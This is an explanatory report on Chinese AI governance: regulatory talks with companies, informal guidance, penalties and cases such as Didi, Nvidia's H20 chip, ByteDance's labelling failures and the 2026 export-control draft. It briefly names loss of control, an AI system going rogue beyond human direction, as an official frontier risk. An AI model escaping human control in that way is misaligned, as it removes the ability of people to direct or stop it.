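# How China governs AI safety through talks with industry, and how this compares with its binding rules

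## Who governs AI in China, and with what tools?

China governs artificial intelligence (AI) through both binding rules and talks with the companies that build it. The rules apply mainly to services open to the public, such as chatbots and image generators. Before launching such a service, the provider usually has to file it with the internet regulator, together with a security assessment. If the provider later breaks the rules, the authorities can order corrections, impose a fine or suspend the service.

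For many risks of the most advanced models, officials have relied instead on soft governance, steering companies through meetings, advice, voluntary standards and commitments, without legal orders or penalties. These risks include frontier risk, meaning severe harm that the most capable models could cause or help cause, such as major cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of human control. The meetings leave far fewer traces than the binding rules, which are public, and much of what outsiders know about them comes from people who spoke to journalists anonymously.

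### The agencies

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the internet regulator and the lead authority for public AI services. It is also the main author and enforcer of the binding rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes, generative AI and the labelling of AI-made content, according to *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* by Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank. Sheehan warns that parts of his account are informed speculation, because outsiders struggle to see the internal politics.

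The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, builds up the country's computing infrastructure and leads AI+, a national plan for spreading AI through the economy. According to Sheehan, after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, the leadership also asked the NDRC to coordinate AI policy across the ministries. The government never announced that role, and Sheehan could not confirm how it works. The NDRC has been listed second among the signatories of key regulations since mid-2023, which is a visible sign of the role.

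The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) oversees the use of AI in industry and does much of the technical work behind the CAC's rules. The Ministry of Science and Technology handles research funding and long-range strategy, and has played little direct part in domestic regulation since a reorganisation in 2023. The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, deals with cybercrime and supervises how companies protect their networks. Sheehan reports that the Ministry of State Security, the civilian intelligence service, takes part in testing related to cyber vulnerabilities. The Ministry of Commerce administers export controls, so it becomes involved when technology might leave the country.

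The agency leading China's AI policy has changed over the years. According to *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025), the science ministry led when it coordinated the 2017 national AI plan, and the CAC had only a marginal role. The CAC took the lead during the crackdown on technology companies between 2020 and 2022. The NDRC began to share that lead after Chinese leaders saw from ChatGPT how far their own companies lagged.

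### Party and state

Most of these bodies are ministries under the State Council, China's cabinet. Chinese Communist Party commissions rank above them and give political direction and approval, but seldom write detailed requirements. The Party also exercises authority inside each ministry through an internal Party committee. Nearly all AI regulations carry the names of the ministries, the NDRC and the CAC, but according to Sheehan, the Party holds the real political power.

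DigiChina's *Behind the Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022) explains that the CAC is a single institution that serves as both a state regulator and the office of the Party's Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission. It sits under the Party's Central Committee, outside the State Council. Cai Qi, the chief of staff of China's leader Xi Jinping, now chairs the commission. The CAC's director, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the Party's Propaganda Department, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. This arrangement puts the regulator close to the top leadership, but also makes it hard to observe. In 2022 DigiChina found that the CAC published no organisation chart, budget or annual report on its disclosure of information, though ordinary agencies normally publish all three.

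A company can face several authorities at once because Chinese law divides supervision by subject, and an AI product involves many subjects. The main rules for chatbots and similar services are the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which seven agencies signed. Under Article 16, departments in eight fields, from internet information to press and publication, each supervise generative AI within their own duties. Commerce and state security are not among the eight, but the list is open-ended and both ministries have powers under other laws. Article 9 of the National People's Congress' *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2025) similarly gives the CAC overall coordination, while telecommunications authorities, the police and other agencies supervise within their own remits. Article 30 of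 that law requires network operators to give technical support to the police and the state security organs.

Agencies have continued to make rules jointly since then. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* reports that MIIT and nine other agencies issued trial rules on ethics reviews of AI research in April 2026. The next month, the CAC, the NDRC and MIIT jointly issued guidelines on AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with limited supervision. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China* dates the guidelines to 8 May.

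Manus, a start-up that makes such agents, came under a different pair of authorities. It had dissolved its Chinese entity, moved its core team to Singapore and agreed to sell itself to a large US technology company for about $2 billion. In April 2026 the NDRC ordered the parties to undo the deal. Morgan Lewis' *The Manus Decision* (2026), a law firm's analysis, traces the order to the security review of foreign investment, a power that the NDRC shares with the Ministry of Commerce. A company that launches a chatbot, is hacked and raises money abroad could therefore deal with the CAC, the police and the NDRC at the same time. For frontier risk, by contrast, Asia Society's analysts find that many institutions have a claim to the subject, but none both specialises in evaluating the risk and has authority across the fields it touches.

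### From public warning to suspension

The Chinese authorities' tools range from public statements addressed to everyone to orders that halt a company's operations. Ranking the tools by force helps readers interpret the news, though officials need not use them in order and often use several at once.

At the bottom is the public warning, in which an agency describes a danger without acting against a company. In June 2026 the Ministry of State Security used its account on WeChat, the messaging app, to caution against relay services, intermediaries through which Chinese users reach foreign models that do not officially serve them. The ministry's worries, in the account of The Star's *Leaks and backdoors* (2026), included data leaks and unauthorised transfers of data abroad. (A warning that a regulator issues to a particular offender is something else. Article 21 of the 2023 measures includes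 it among the sanctions.)

In a consultation meeting, officials hear companies' views or discuss possible policy with them, without alleging a breach. Reuters reported in July 2026 that authorities had spent the previous month talking to leading companies about restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai attended. China Economic Review's *Beijing weighing up curbing overseas access to top Chinese AI models* (2026) attributes the account to three unnamed people who were not authorised to speak. According to *China Could Restrict Global Access to Alibaba and ByteDance AI Models* (2026), a summary of the same Reuters report, the Ministry of Commerce led the discussion and the proposals might never take effect.

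Officials can also give companies informal instructions, which Chinese officials and investors often call window guidance. These are unpublished requests that officials expect companies to follow without a legal order. In April 2026 Bloomberg News, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that the NDRC and other regulators had told several private technology companies, including the AI start-ups Moonshot AI and StepFun, to refuse US investment unless the government explicitly approved it. Reuters' *China to curb US investment in tech companies Bloomberg News reports* repeated the story but noted that Reuters could not immediately verify it. The following month an NDRC spokesperson, Li Chao, denied it: "We have never required Chinese technology companies not to accept foreign investment." The Standard's *China does not make tech firms reject foreign investment NDRC says* reports the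 denial and Li's reminder that such investment must comply with Chinese law. Read narrowly, both accounts can be true, because Li denied a general requirement to refuse foreign investment, while Bloomberg described guidance to refuse US investment without government approval. Nothing on the public record settles the matter, which is the usual difficulty with informal instructions.

A regulatory talk (*yuetan*) is a meeting to which an authority summons a company's managers to raise a problem and ask for correction. Chinese law explicitly provides for such talks, unlike informal instructions, and the authority often announces them. On 28 April 2026, the CAC disclosed that authorities had summoned the operators of three ByteDance products for failing to label AI-generated content properly. *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps* (Jiang, 2026) identifies the products as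 a video editor, an app for chatting with virtual characters and a platform for generating images and video. According to Reuters, the CAC's statement also mentioned an order to correct the fault, a warning and penalties, but gave no details of them.

A correction order starts formal enforcement, meaning the use of legal measures against a company. In November 2025, internet regulators gave a group of mobile apps deadlines to fix their labelling of AI content, and removed apps from stores or shut them down, according to MLex's *China moves against mobile apps over lapses in AI-content labeling rules* (2025).

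Fines and suspensions are the heaviest tools, and the best-known case of both is the ride-hailing company Didi. In July 2021, two days after Didi raised $4.4 billion on the New York stock market, the CAC opened a cybersecurity review of the company and suspended the registration of new users. It soon ordered app stores to remove Didi's apps. More than a year later, it fined Didi $1.2 billion and withheld the full decision on grounds of national security. According to DigiChina, Didi may have angered the CAC by listing its shares after the CAC had asked for a delay. If so, ignoring a request contributed to one of the harshest penalties a Chinese technology company has received, which gave other companies a reason to comply with officials' requests even when no law was cited.

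Under Article 21 of the 2023 generative AI measures, regulators first look to the penalties in existing laws, such as those on cybersecurity and data. If none applies, they may warn a provider, criticise it publicly or order a correction within a set time. They may suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious.

### The development-and-security formula

Officials justify both leniency and severity with the same formula, that development and security deserve equal weight. Article 3 of the 2023 measures makes it a principle of state policy for generative AI, and Article 4 of the Cybersecurity Law applies a version of it to computer networks. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, traces the idea to Xi's 2014 declaration that "development is the foundation of security, and security is a ..." The Ministry of Commerce repeated the formula when the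 US government ordered its civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI, in a statement that Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reported in October.

The formula doesn't specify how much growth to give up for a given reduction in risk, so the balance shifts. In April 2023 the CAC published draft generative AI rules that would have required developers to ensure the truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity of training data and outputs. Singer and Sheehan call that standard effectively impossible to meet. Chinese scholars objected in print, and companies, especially Baidu, quietly lobbied against it. Article 7 of the final rules only requires providers to take effective measures to increase those qualities in their training data. That same year, the government created the National Data Administration under the NDRC to promote the economic use of data.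 This took some power over data away from the CAC, which had focused on restricting its use.

Singer and Sheehan see a policy cycle in which Chinese leaders favour growth when they feel technologically weak and reassert control when they feel strong. The pattern fits 2017 to 2024 well, but it rests on only a few policy shifts. They say it gives little guidance after early 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model and technological confidence rose while the economy stayed weak. In his speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi encouraged open source, then called for security and controllability. Some listeners took the speech as an endorsement of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone with enough computing power can download and run, but Webster thinks the government has yet to decide how to balance these aims.

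### What counts as a security risk

Mandarin generally uses one word, *anquan*, for both "safety" and "security," and officials apply it to dangers that have little in common.

The oldest concern in Chinese AI regulation is political content, which the CAC calls "content security". Article 4 of the 2023 measures requires services to uphold the Core Socialist Values, the Party's official list of public virtues, and forbids content that incites subversion or separatism. Sheehan reports that the CAC focused mostly on this kind of risk for most of the past five years. Data security is about who holds personal or other sensitive information and whether it crosses the border. It was the stated concern in the Didi case and in the warning about relay services.

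Cyberattacks have recently become a higher priority. Over roughly the past two years, the CAC and the technical bodies under it have begun to address AI-enabled attacks, along with psychological harm to users and the practical risks of agents. When the legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, it added an article on AI that supports research and computing infrastructure and, in the same sentence, calls for stronger risk monitoring and security supervision.

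Concern about technology leakage is about who obtains a model, so a model that passes every political test in its filing could still trouble the Ministry of Commerce. One proposal in the July 2026 talks would have made the leak or theft of proprietary AI technology a national security offence. Existing export law gives officials little basis for controlling such transfers. Morgan Lewis' lawyers point out that China's catalogue of restricted technologies has no specific entry for large language models, generative AI or agents, which is why the NDRC used the broader investment review against the Manus sale.

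Loss of control, the risk that people could no longer direct or stop an AI system, entered official documents through technical bodies. In September 2025, China's cybersecurity standards committee and its national computer emergency centre issued version 2.0 of an AI Safety Governance Framework under CAC guidance. It covers loss of control as well as misuse for cyberattacks and for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Asia Society considers it the closest thing China has to an official classification of frontier risks. Xi ended the July 2026 speech by calling for better safeguards against loss of control. Webster, drawing on Sheehan's annotations, cautions that "control" had a broader meaning in the speech, though it certainly included preventing an AI system from going rogue.

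## What is a regulatory talk in Chinese law?

The Chinese word for a regulatory talk, *yuetan*, means a conversation by appointment, and English translations of Chinese laws usually render it as "interview". Officials used such talks in many fields before AI companies had to attend them. In May 2014, for example, the environment ministry issued interim measures for summoning local officials who had neglected their environmental duties. *Environmental Talks* (Zhang Feng, 2018) describes how the ministry warned these officials, told them what was wrong and pressed them to correct it. The CAC wrote rules for its own talks in 2015.

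### From news websites to data

The CAC issued its provisions on talks with internet news services on 28 April 2015, and they took effect that June. The provisions have only ten articles, and China Justice Observer's *Provisions on the Interview of Entities Providing Internet News Information Services* lists them as still valid. They largely put the CAC's existing practice into writing. It had summoned the web portals Sina and NetEase earlier that year, and according to MLex's *China’s Internet regulator publishes rules on handling online news service providers* (2015), companies had corrected illegal practices after trial talks with the CAC and its local offices. Independent Chinese PEN Center's *China’s New Internet Rules Raise Questions Over Role of Agency* (2015) likened the talks to invitations to "drink tea", the sessions at which state security police warn and question dissidents.

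Legislators then put talks into three laws with a much wider reach. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress adopted the Cybersecurity Law in November 2016, and the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law followed in 2021. The Cybersecurity Law's clause on talks was Article 56 until 1 January 2026, when the amended law came into force and it became Article 58, with the same substance. Cyberday's *Article 56*, a compliance guide, still uses the old number. The corresponding clauses are Article 44 of the Data Security Law and Article 64 of the Personal Information Protection Law.

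| Legal basis | What triggers a talk | Who may hold it | Whom they may summon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 CAC provisions | A serious violation by an internet news service | The CAC and its local offices | The service's head or editor-in-chief |
| Cybersecurity Law, Article 58 | A relatively significant security risk in a network, or a security incident | Government departments at provincial level or above | The network operator's legal representative or principal manager |
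| Data Security Law, Article 44 | A relatively significant security risk in data handling | Departments that supervise data security | The organisations and individuals concerned |
| Personal Information Protection Law, Article 64 | A relatively significant risk in handling personal information, or a security incident | Departments that protect personal information | The data handler's legal representative or principal manager |

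The 2015 provisions require a serious violation, but the three laws require only a risk, so an authority can use them to summon a company that has broken no rule. This makes talks well suited to dangers that the binding AI rules do not cover, though the wording fits frontier risk awkwardly. Article 58 concerns risks in a network, and Article 76 defines cybersecurity as keeping networks stable and reliable and protecting the data in them. A model that attackers could use to break into networks comes close to posing such a risk. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon does not obviously endanger any network, so officials who wanted to summon its developer might have to find another legal basis or hold a consultation meeting instead.

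### How a talk proceeds

A talk usually begins with a complaint, an inspection or an incident. Under the 2015 provisions, officials could summon a company for, among other things, failing to deal promptly with complaints or illegal information, or making illegitimate profits by publishing or deleting news, according to Chinascope's *China Tightens Internet Censorship by Interviewing Internet Companies* (2015). The provisions require officials to tell the company why they are summoning it and to arrange the time, place and participants. At least two enforcement officers must attend, show their identification and keep a record.

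Under Article 58, only provincial and national departments can hold talks, but city officials hold talks under other rules. MLex's *China's Changsha cyberspace regulator details 2025 enforcement, flags seven cases* reports that internet regulators in Changsha, a provincial capital, held 259 enforcement talks in 2025. Several authorities can also jointly summon several companies. In May 2025, the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), which enforces competition law, held a talk with the food delivery platforms JD.com, Meituan and Ele.me. Two ministries and two Party bodies also took part, according to Digital Policy Alert's *State Administration for Market Regulation and other departments held talks* (2025).

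At the meeting, officials describe the problem and state what they want. Their demands vary greatly in precision. They told the food delivery companies to obey several named laws, strengthen their internal management and compete according to the rules, which added little to the companies' existing duties. When Guizhou province's market regulator summoned five travel platforms that August, it named specific practices, such as forcing merchants to deal with only one platform, and required the companies to inspect themselves and correct what they found. Officials can also use a talk to demand information, as they did with the chipmaker Nvidia.

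After the talk, Article 58 requires the operator to take measures "in accordance with the requirements" and remove the danger, but it contains no procedure for checking whether the operator has done so. Under the 2015 provisions, the authority evaluates the correction, or can commission a third party to do so, and records the talk in the company's annual inspection file. A news service whose licence depends on that inspection therefore has a reason to take the talk seriously even if it is never fined.

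The authority may publish the talk but doesn't have to. Zhang treats public and non-public talks as separate types, and outsiders mostly learn of the public ones. Changsha's regulators disclosed a total of 259 talks but singled out only seven enforcement cases, which gives an idea of how much remains hidden. Studies based only on official announcements therefore rely on a selection made by the authorities.

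If a company refuses to comply, the consequences depend on what it did wrong. None of the penalty clauses in the amended Cybersecurity Law mentions Article 58, according to the translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Authorities instead punish the breach that prompted the talk, and the penalty is heavier if the company refuses to correct it. Under Article 61, an operator that neglects basic network protection faces a correction order, a warning and possibly a fine of 10,000 to 50,000 renminbi. If it refuses to correct the fault, the fine rises to between 50,000 and 500,000 renminbi. Under Article 69, an operator that refuses to correct its failure to remove banned content can be fined up to 2 million renminbi and lose its licence. But if officials summoned a company over a risk that breaches no rule, they cannot penalise it under these clauses.

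Companies also have a legal incentive to cooperate. Under Article 73, authorities must reduce or waive penalties where China's general law on administrative penalties provides for it. The CAC applied this idea in the 2022 draft *Provisions on Procedures for Administrative Law Enforcement by Cyberspace Departments*, translated by DigiChina, under which a company would escape punishment if it quickly corrected a minor violation that had done no harm.

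A talk can also come before a penalty instead of replacing it. Article 38 of the CAC's enforcement procedures, in force since June 2023, allows officials to hold a talk before they decide on a penalty, according to WilmerHale's *China’s CAC Promulgates Administrative Law Enforcement Procedures* (2023). The 2017 version had a similar clause and required a written transcript, as DigiChina's *Regulations for Internet Content Management Administration Law Enforcement Procedures* shows. News that the CAC has summoned a company could therefore mean that officials hope to avoid a penalty or are already preparing one.

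### Advice, coercion or a sanction on reputation?

Chinese legal scholars disagree about what kind of act a talk is. The classification affects whether a company can sue the authority.

One view is that a regulatory talk is a form of advice. *On Tax Interview Mechanism* classes talks between tax offices and taxpayers as non-coercive acts that prevent disputes. Chinese administrative law classes official advice and encouragement as "administrative guidance". The Supreme People's Court excluded such guidance from administrative lawsuits in a 2018 judicial interpretation, so a company can't sue over a talk if it counts as guidance. *Analysis of the Judicial Review of Administrative Guidance* argues that courts should be able to review guidance because officials can abuse it like any other power.

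The wording of Article 58 makes it hard to treat every talk as advice. Advice can normally be declined, but a network operator "shall take measures" after a talk. This supports scholars who see the talk as a coercive act that imposes a duty. Others take a position in between. Ng (2026), in an article on Chinese competition enforcement, places the talk between guidance and investigation, and says it has no direct legal effect but is often followed by stronger measures. Drawing on German law, Wang Kai (2018) argues in *On the Definition of Factual Administrative Act* that some official acts affect people's rights and duties even though the authority did not intend that effect. This theory could fit Ng's view, since a talk could then harm a company's legal interests without being a formal decision.

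When a talk is published, investors, customers and business partners learn that the state has found fault with the company. The Cybersecurity Law lists a "notice of criticism" among its penalties, and the announcement of a talk can look much the same to the public. Wang Ruixue (2020), in *Soft-Law Tools from the Perspective of Public Governance*, urges special caution with sanctions that affect reputation. Before imposing a penalty, however, the CAC must tell the company what it proposes and why, and hear its defence. For a large fine or a suspension of business, the company can demand a hearing within five working days. WilmerHale's account of the procedures mentions no comparable protection for a company that the CAC only summons to a talk.

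Zhang reports earlier criticism that talks impose liability without proper legal authority and leave the rights and duties of those summoned unclear. Much of this dispute persists because scholars try to give one legal character to meetings that differ widely. A general appeal to strengthen management resembles advice, while a written demand to change a product by a certain date is effectively an order, and a court would have more reason to review it. The firmest ground for a challenge is a penalty, which the CAC's procedures have allowed companies to contest through administrative review and a lawsuit since at least 2017. A company that objects only to the talk may have to risk disobeying it and wait for a decision it can appeal.

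### The enforcement pyramid

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite set out a well-known Western model in which regulators talk first and punish later. They pictured enforcement as a pyramid. Regulators do most of their work at the wide base, where they try to persuade companies to comply. If persuasion fails, they move up to warning letters, then to civil and criminal penalties, and finally to suspending or revoking a licence. When the company starts to cooperate, regulators move back down.

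Companies that would comply willingly may become resentful and defensive if a regulator begins with punishment. Companies that would rather not comply need to believe that they will be punished if they hold out, so persuasion at the base depends on a credible threat at the top, even if the regulator rarely carries it out. Kolieb, in *When to Punish, When to Persuade and When to Reward*, finds that the model still appeals to policymakers and scholars after more than two decades, but proposes a diamond shape to fix several drawbacks. As the title suggests, the change includes rewards, which matter in China too, where some of the agencies that supervise AI companies also promote the industry.

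The proportions of talks to penalties in Changsha are what Ayres and Braithwaite would expect. The city's internet regulators penalised 15 companies in 2025 and held about 17 talks for every company they punished. It is unclear from the totals how many of the 15 had first attended a talk, or how many of the other companies corrected their faults.

SAMR has gone further and written the steps down in its 2023 "Three Letters and One Notice" system, which Ng describes. A company first receives a reminder. If it does nothing, or if suspected monopolistic conduct has already harmed the public, the authority summons it to a talk and sets a deadline for a written correction plan. An investigation can follow, and then a penalty. Provincial authorities generally handle the reminder and the talk, while SAMR handles the later steps.

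Regulatory talks can fail to change a company's conduct, as they appear to have done with the travel platform Ctrip. Ctrip was one of the five companies that Guizhou's regulator summoned in August 2025. The next month, the market regulator in the city of Zhengzhou also summoned it and ordered it to correct unreasonable restrictions on merchants. SAMR opened an investigation in January 2026 and in July imposed a penalty of 5.18 billion renminbi (about $720 million), made up of 3.52 billion in fines and 1.66 billion in confiscated gains. Ng concludes that companies can treat local talks as an easy way to delay, and suggests clearer triggers for escalation, published deadlines and independent audits. Ng acknowledges that the details of Ctrip's compliance efforts are not public. The main evidence that the talks failed is that SAMR found the same practices the local regulators had identified.

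Ctrip's case partly supports the pyramid, because a severe penalty followed. But the local talks took place outside SAMR's written system, and Ng could not establish whether Ctrip received a reminder or a summons under that system. The company may have doubted that a meeting in Guizhou or Zhengzhou would lead to a national investigation.

There is little statistical evidence on whether talks work. Liu and Fan (2023), in *Do Administrative Inspections and Talks Improve Platform Regulation?*, tested this on ride-hailing companies by checking whether the sentiment of posts on Weibo, a social media platform, changed when the authorities held inspections or talks. Both led to an immediate improvement that did not last, and the result for inspections was more robust. This fits the idea that talks need to be backed by tougher measures. However, the study measured public feeling about the platforms,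 which may improve when people see officials act even if the companies change little.

The pyramid fits less well when Chinese authorities use several tools at once. In the ByteDance labelling case of April 2026, the announcement of the talk also mentioned a correction order, a warning and penalties, so persuasion was not a separate stage whose outcome decided whether penalties followed. In the pyramid, the regulator also responds to how each company behaves, whereas in special campaigns, which involve many talks, officials set priorities in advance for a whole industry.

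### Didi

Didi's case reportedly began with advice less formal than a regulatory talk. In July 2021, The Wall Street Journal, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that the CAC had suggested weeks earlier that Didi postpone its New York listing and examine its network security. By this account nobody ordered the company to stop, and it listed on 30 June. Didi said it had not known before the listing that the CAC would open a review and have its app removed, but this does not address whether it had been advised to wait.

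The official record starts on 2 July with the cybersecurity review, a different legal instrument from a talk. The review let the authorities restrict Didi before they had published any finding against it. WilmerHale notes that the CAC opened reviews of two truck-hailing services and a recruitment app the same month. Their owners had also just listed in the United States. The CAC may therefore have been reacting to foreign listings in general, and to the data Chinese companies might disclose abroad, as well as to Didi's conduct.

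When the CAC announced Didi's fine in July 2022, it also fined the company's chairman and president 1 million renminbi each. The regulator listed 16 violations, most involving the collection and handling of personal information. It also accused Didi of evading supervision in bad faith and of refusing to carry out explicit demands from regulators, but didn't specify which demands. The accusation is consistent with the press reports about the listing but doesn't confirm them, and the violations would have been punishable even if Didi had followed all the advice.

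By then the reported request had become a rule. Since February 2022, the Cybersecurity Review Measures have required platforms with the personal information of more than a million users to apply for a review before they list abroad. A company in Didi's position would now have a published rule to follow, rather than having to guess how seriously officials meant their advice.

Didi's case fits the bottom and top of Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid, with little in between. If the reports are right, the CAC went from an unpublished suggestion to restrictions that stopped the company's growth, without a public talk or a deadline for correction. In the pyramid, the regulator escalates gradually so that a company has a chance to change course, but there is no public record that Didi had one.

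### Nvidia

In July 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it would again allow sales to China of the H20, an AI chip the company had designed to comply with US export controls. On 31 July, the CAC announced that it had summoned Nvidia over security risks in the chip. It cited calls by US lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips, and statements by American experts that Nvidia already had mature technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely. It asked the company to explain the risk of backdoors (hidden means of access) in the chip and to submit supporting documents. Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors.

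The CAC cited the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law, but gave no article numbers, and it is not obvious which law applies. The Cybersecurity Law's talk clause covers network operators, defined as the owners and managers of networks and the providers of network services, but Nvidia was summoned as a seller of chips. The Data Security Law allows talks with a broader range of organisations, though it too requires a risk in data handling. Officials could have used the Cybersecurity Law's ban on malicious programs in network products if they had proved that there was a backdoor, but the announcement contained no such finding.

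Information about what followed for Nvidia's customers comes mostly from anonymous sources. In August 2025, Reuters reported that the authorities had summoned Chinese companies, including Tencent and ByteDance, to ask why they were buying the H20, and had expressed concern about information risks. Its sources said officials had not ordered the companies to stop. Bloomberg News reported notices discouraging use of the chip, especially for government work. In September, the Financial Times reported that the CAC had told large technology companies to end their tests and orders of another Nvidia chip made for China, the RTX Pro 6000D. These accounts describe increasingly forceful requests, but no published order confirms them.

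Nvidia told investors in November 2025 that it had sold only about $50 million worth of H20 chips in the previous quarter, and that large orders had not materialised because of geopolitical issues and growing competition in China. Buyers may have been following informal instructions, distrusting American supply after months of changing export rules, or starting to prefer domestic chips, but the sales figures can't separate these causes.

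The pressure on Nvidia spread to other companies more than it grew in severity. The CAC publicly questioned Nvidia, and officials then reportedly pressured its customers, who had not been accused of wrongdoing. Meanwhile, SAMR was pursuing Nvidia in a formal competition case, and in September 2025 it announced a preliminary finding that the company had breached conditions attached to an earlier acquisition. Nvidia could contest a penalty in that case, but it had no comparable remedy against instructions to its customers, who had no published decision to appeal.

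## What have officials discussed with model developers?

Most of the known contacts between Chinese officials and AI model developers in 2025 and 2026 concerned keeping technology, investment and staff under Chinese control. Officials have discussed harm from advanced models, such as cyberattacks, mainly in public essays and press conferences. Journalists learned of most of the private contacts from anonymous sources, so others have probably gone unreported.

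| Date | Officials | Companies | Subject | What followed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Unnamed authorities | Tencent, ByteDance and others | Purchases of Nvidia's H20 chip | No order to stop buying, according to the sources | Reuters, anonymous sources |
| April 2026 | NDRC and other regulators | Moonshot AI, StepFun and others | US investment | The NDRC denied requiring companies to refuse foreign investment | Bloomberg, anonymous sources |
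| April 2026 | Authorities named by the CAC | ByteDance | Missing labels on AI-made content | Correction order, warning and penalties | CAC announcement |
| By May 2026 | Unnamed agencies | Staff of Alibaba, DeepSeek and other private firms | Approval for foreign travel | Extension to some families by September | Bloomberg, anonymous sources |
| June to early July 2026 | Ministry of Commerce, with the NDRC | Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and possibly others | Foreign access to models, theft of technology, funding | Draft export controls in October, though no official has confirmed a link | Reuters, three anonymous sources |
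| Before 16 October 2026 | Commerce and science ministries, with industry regulators | "Main companies", unnamed | The draft export controls | Publication of the draft | Official statement |

Of these contacts, only the ByteDance talk was mainly about harm to the public from a company's AI products. The questions about Nvidia's chips concerned data security. InternetUA's *They Fear Technology Leaks* (2026) mentions another data security inquiry, in which the CAC looked into whether DeepSeek and Moonshot AI had passed users' requests to a US model. The contacts about investment, travel and foreign access to models concerned technology leaving China. The export controls address both security and the loss of technology, because they also cover AI tools for hacking.

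### The commerce ministry's meetings

The best-documented private contacts are the consultation meetings that Reuters reported in July 2026. The Ministry of Commerce led the meetings, and NDRC officials attended. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) carries the full report.

Three people told Reuters about the meetings and named the companies, but fewer described each proposal. Two said participants discussed limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, whether closed or more open. A company can cut off foreign customers from a closed model at any time because it runs the model on its own servers. But once a company publishes an open-weight model, anyone can copy it, so a limit would have to come before release. That may be why the talks covered unreleased models, and why two sources said the restrictions might apply only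 to future models.

The companies had a lot to lose. Alibaba's Qwen and ByteDance's Doubao are among the most widely used models in China, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 had attracted attention in Silicon Valley for nearly matching the leading US models at a fraction of the cost. All three companies offer both closed and open-weight models. Reuters did not report what they said at the meetings, so it is unclear whether they objected.

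Only one source described the other two proposals. Officials discussed treating leaks and theft of companies' AI technology as national security offences. Because the proposal covered leaks, it could have applied to employees who disclosed their employer's technology as well as to outside thieves. Officials also raised the possibility of restricting who could fund domestic AI start-ups. This resembles the guidance on US investment that Bloomberg reported in April and the NDRC disputed in May. With a published rule, companies could at least have checked whether such a restriction existed.

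The meetings came during a wider effort to stop AI technology from leaving China. In early June, authorities had tightened control of overseas deals involving Chinese investors, technology or data. The NDRC had already blocked the sale of Manus. Reuters' sources also said that officials were investigating whether Manus and other start-ups that had moved abroad had broken export control laws.

### The worry about Mythos

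Two of Reuters' sources said Chinese authorities were deeply worried about Mythos, a model that the US company Anthropic designed for cybersecurity professionals. The authorities feared that it could exploit software vulnerabilities and that the US government might use it against Chinese interests. Reuters did not say whether officials raised Mythos at the meetings, so this is better evidence of what worried them than of what they asked the companies to do.

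A model that finds software flaws can help a defender repair them or an attacker break in. Chinese organisations could not use Mythos for defence. In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's most advanced model for the general public. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models worldwide. The US government later lifted its controls on Fable, but in July only some trusted US organisations had access to Mythos. Stan (2026), in *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos*, wrote that China feared a closed American model it could not access.

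Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese cybersecurity company 360, has said that China needs to develop its own Mythos. He has a commercial interest in saying so, because 360 sells security products to the government. But AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), another Reuters report, also describes Chinese companies seeking to develop their own versions. Concern about a dangerous capability may therefore be leading Chinese developers to build it.

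Restricting exports of Chinese models could make it harder for foreigners to obtain a Chinese equivalent of Mythos and use it against Chinese systems, though it would not make Mythos itself less dangerous. The Ministry of Commerce gave a similar reason when it proposed export controls three months after Reuters' report.

### The October export controls

On 16 October 2026, the commerce and science ministries published a draft revision of China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted technology exports. Of the 40 technologies they proposed to add, 23 concern AI and the rest concern biomedicine and solar power. The AI additions would fill much of the gap that lawyers at Morgan Lewis had noticed in the existing catalogue.

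Companies would not be allowed to export the prohibited technologies. These include AI that generates and alters malicious code. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), they also include the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, and of agents that serve critical infrastructure, national defence or core government work. AI that helps find software vulnerabilities would be on the restricted list, so exporters would need a licence.

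The draft is the clearest sign that the July report was broadly right. The Ministry of Commerce said in published answers to journalists that the two ministries had heard the main companies' opinions in advance. It did not name the companies or say when the ministries had met them. The ministry, the subject and the timing fit Reuters' account, but officials may have held other meetings. The ministry also said the revision was routine and did not target any country.

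The draft is milder than companies might have expected from the July discussions. Foreigners could still use Chinese models, including restricted ones, through websites, apps and application programming interfaces (APIs), which let other software send requests to a model. The controls would apply when a company installed a restricted model on servers abroad, but it could get an automatic licence if it used its own foreign cloud. AI technology released as open source would also qualify for automatic licences, and technology already in the public domain would be exempt.

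Companies may have persuaded officials to narrow the controls, just as they helped to narrow the generative AI rules in 2023. Alternatively, Reuters' sources may have described options that the officials never favoured.

These exemptions also limit how much harm from models the controls could prevent. The ministry said it wanted to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. But if a foreign hacker used a restricted model through an API, the ministry would not count this as technology leaving China, so the export controls would not apply. The controls also would not stop a developer from building a dangerous model and offering it inside China. They mainly determine who can possess the technology, and other rules would have to govern its use.

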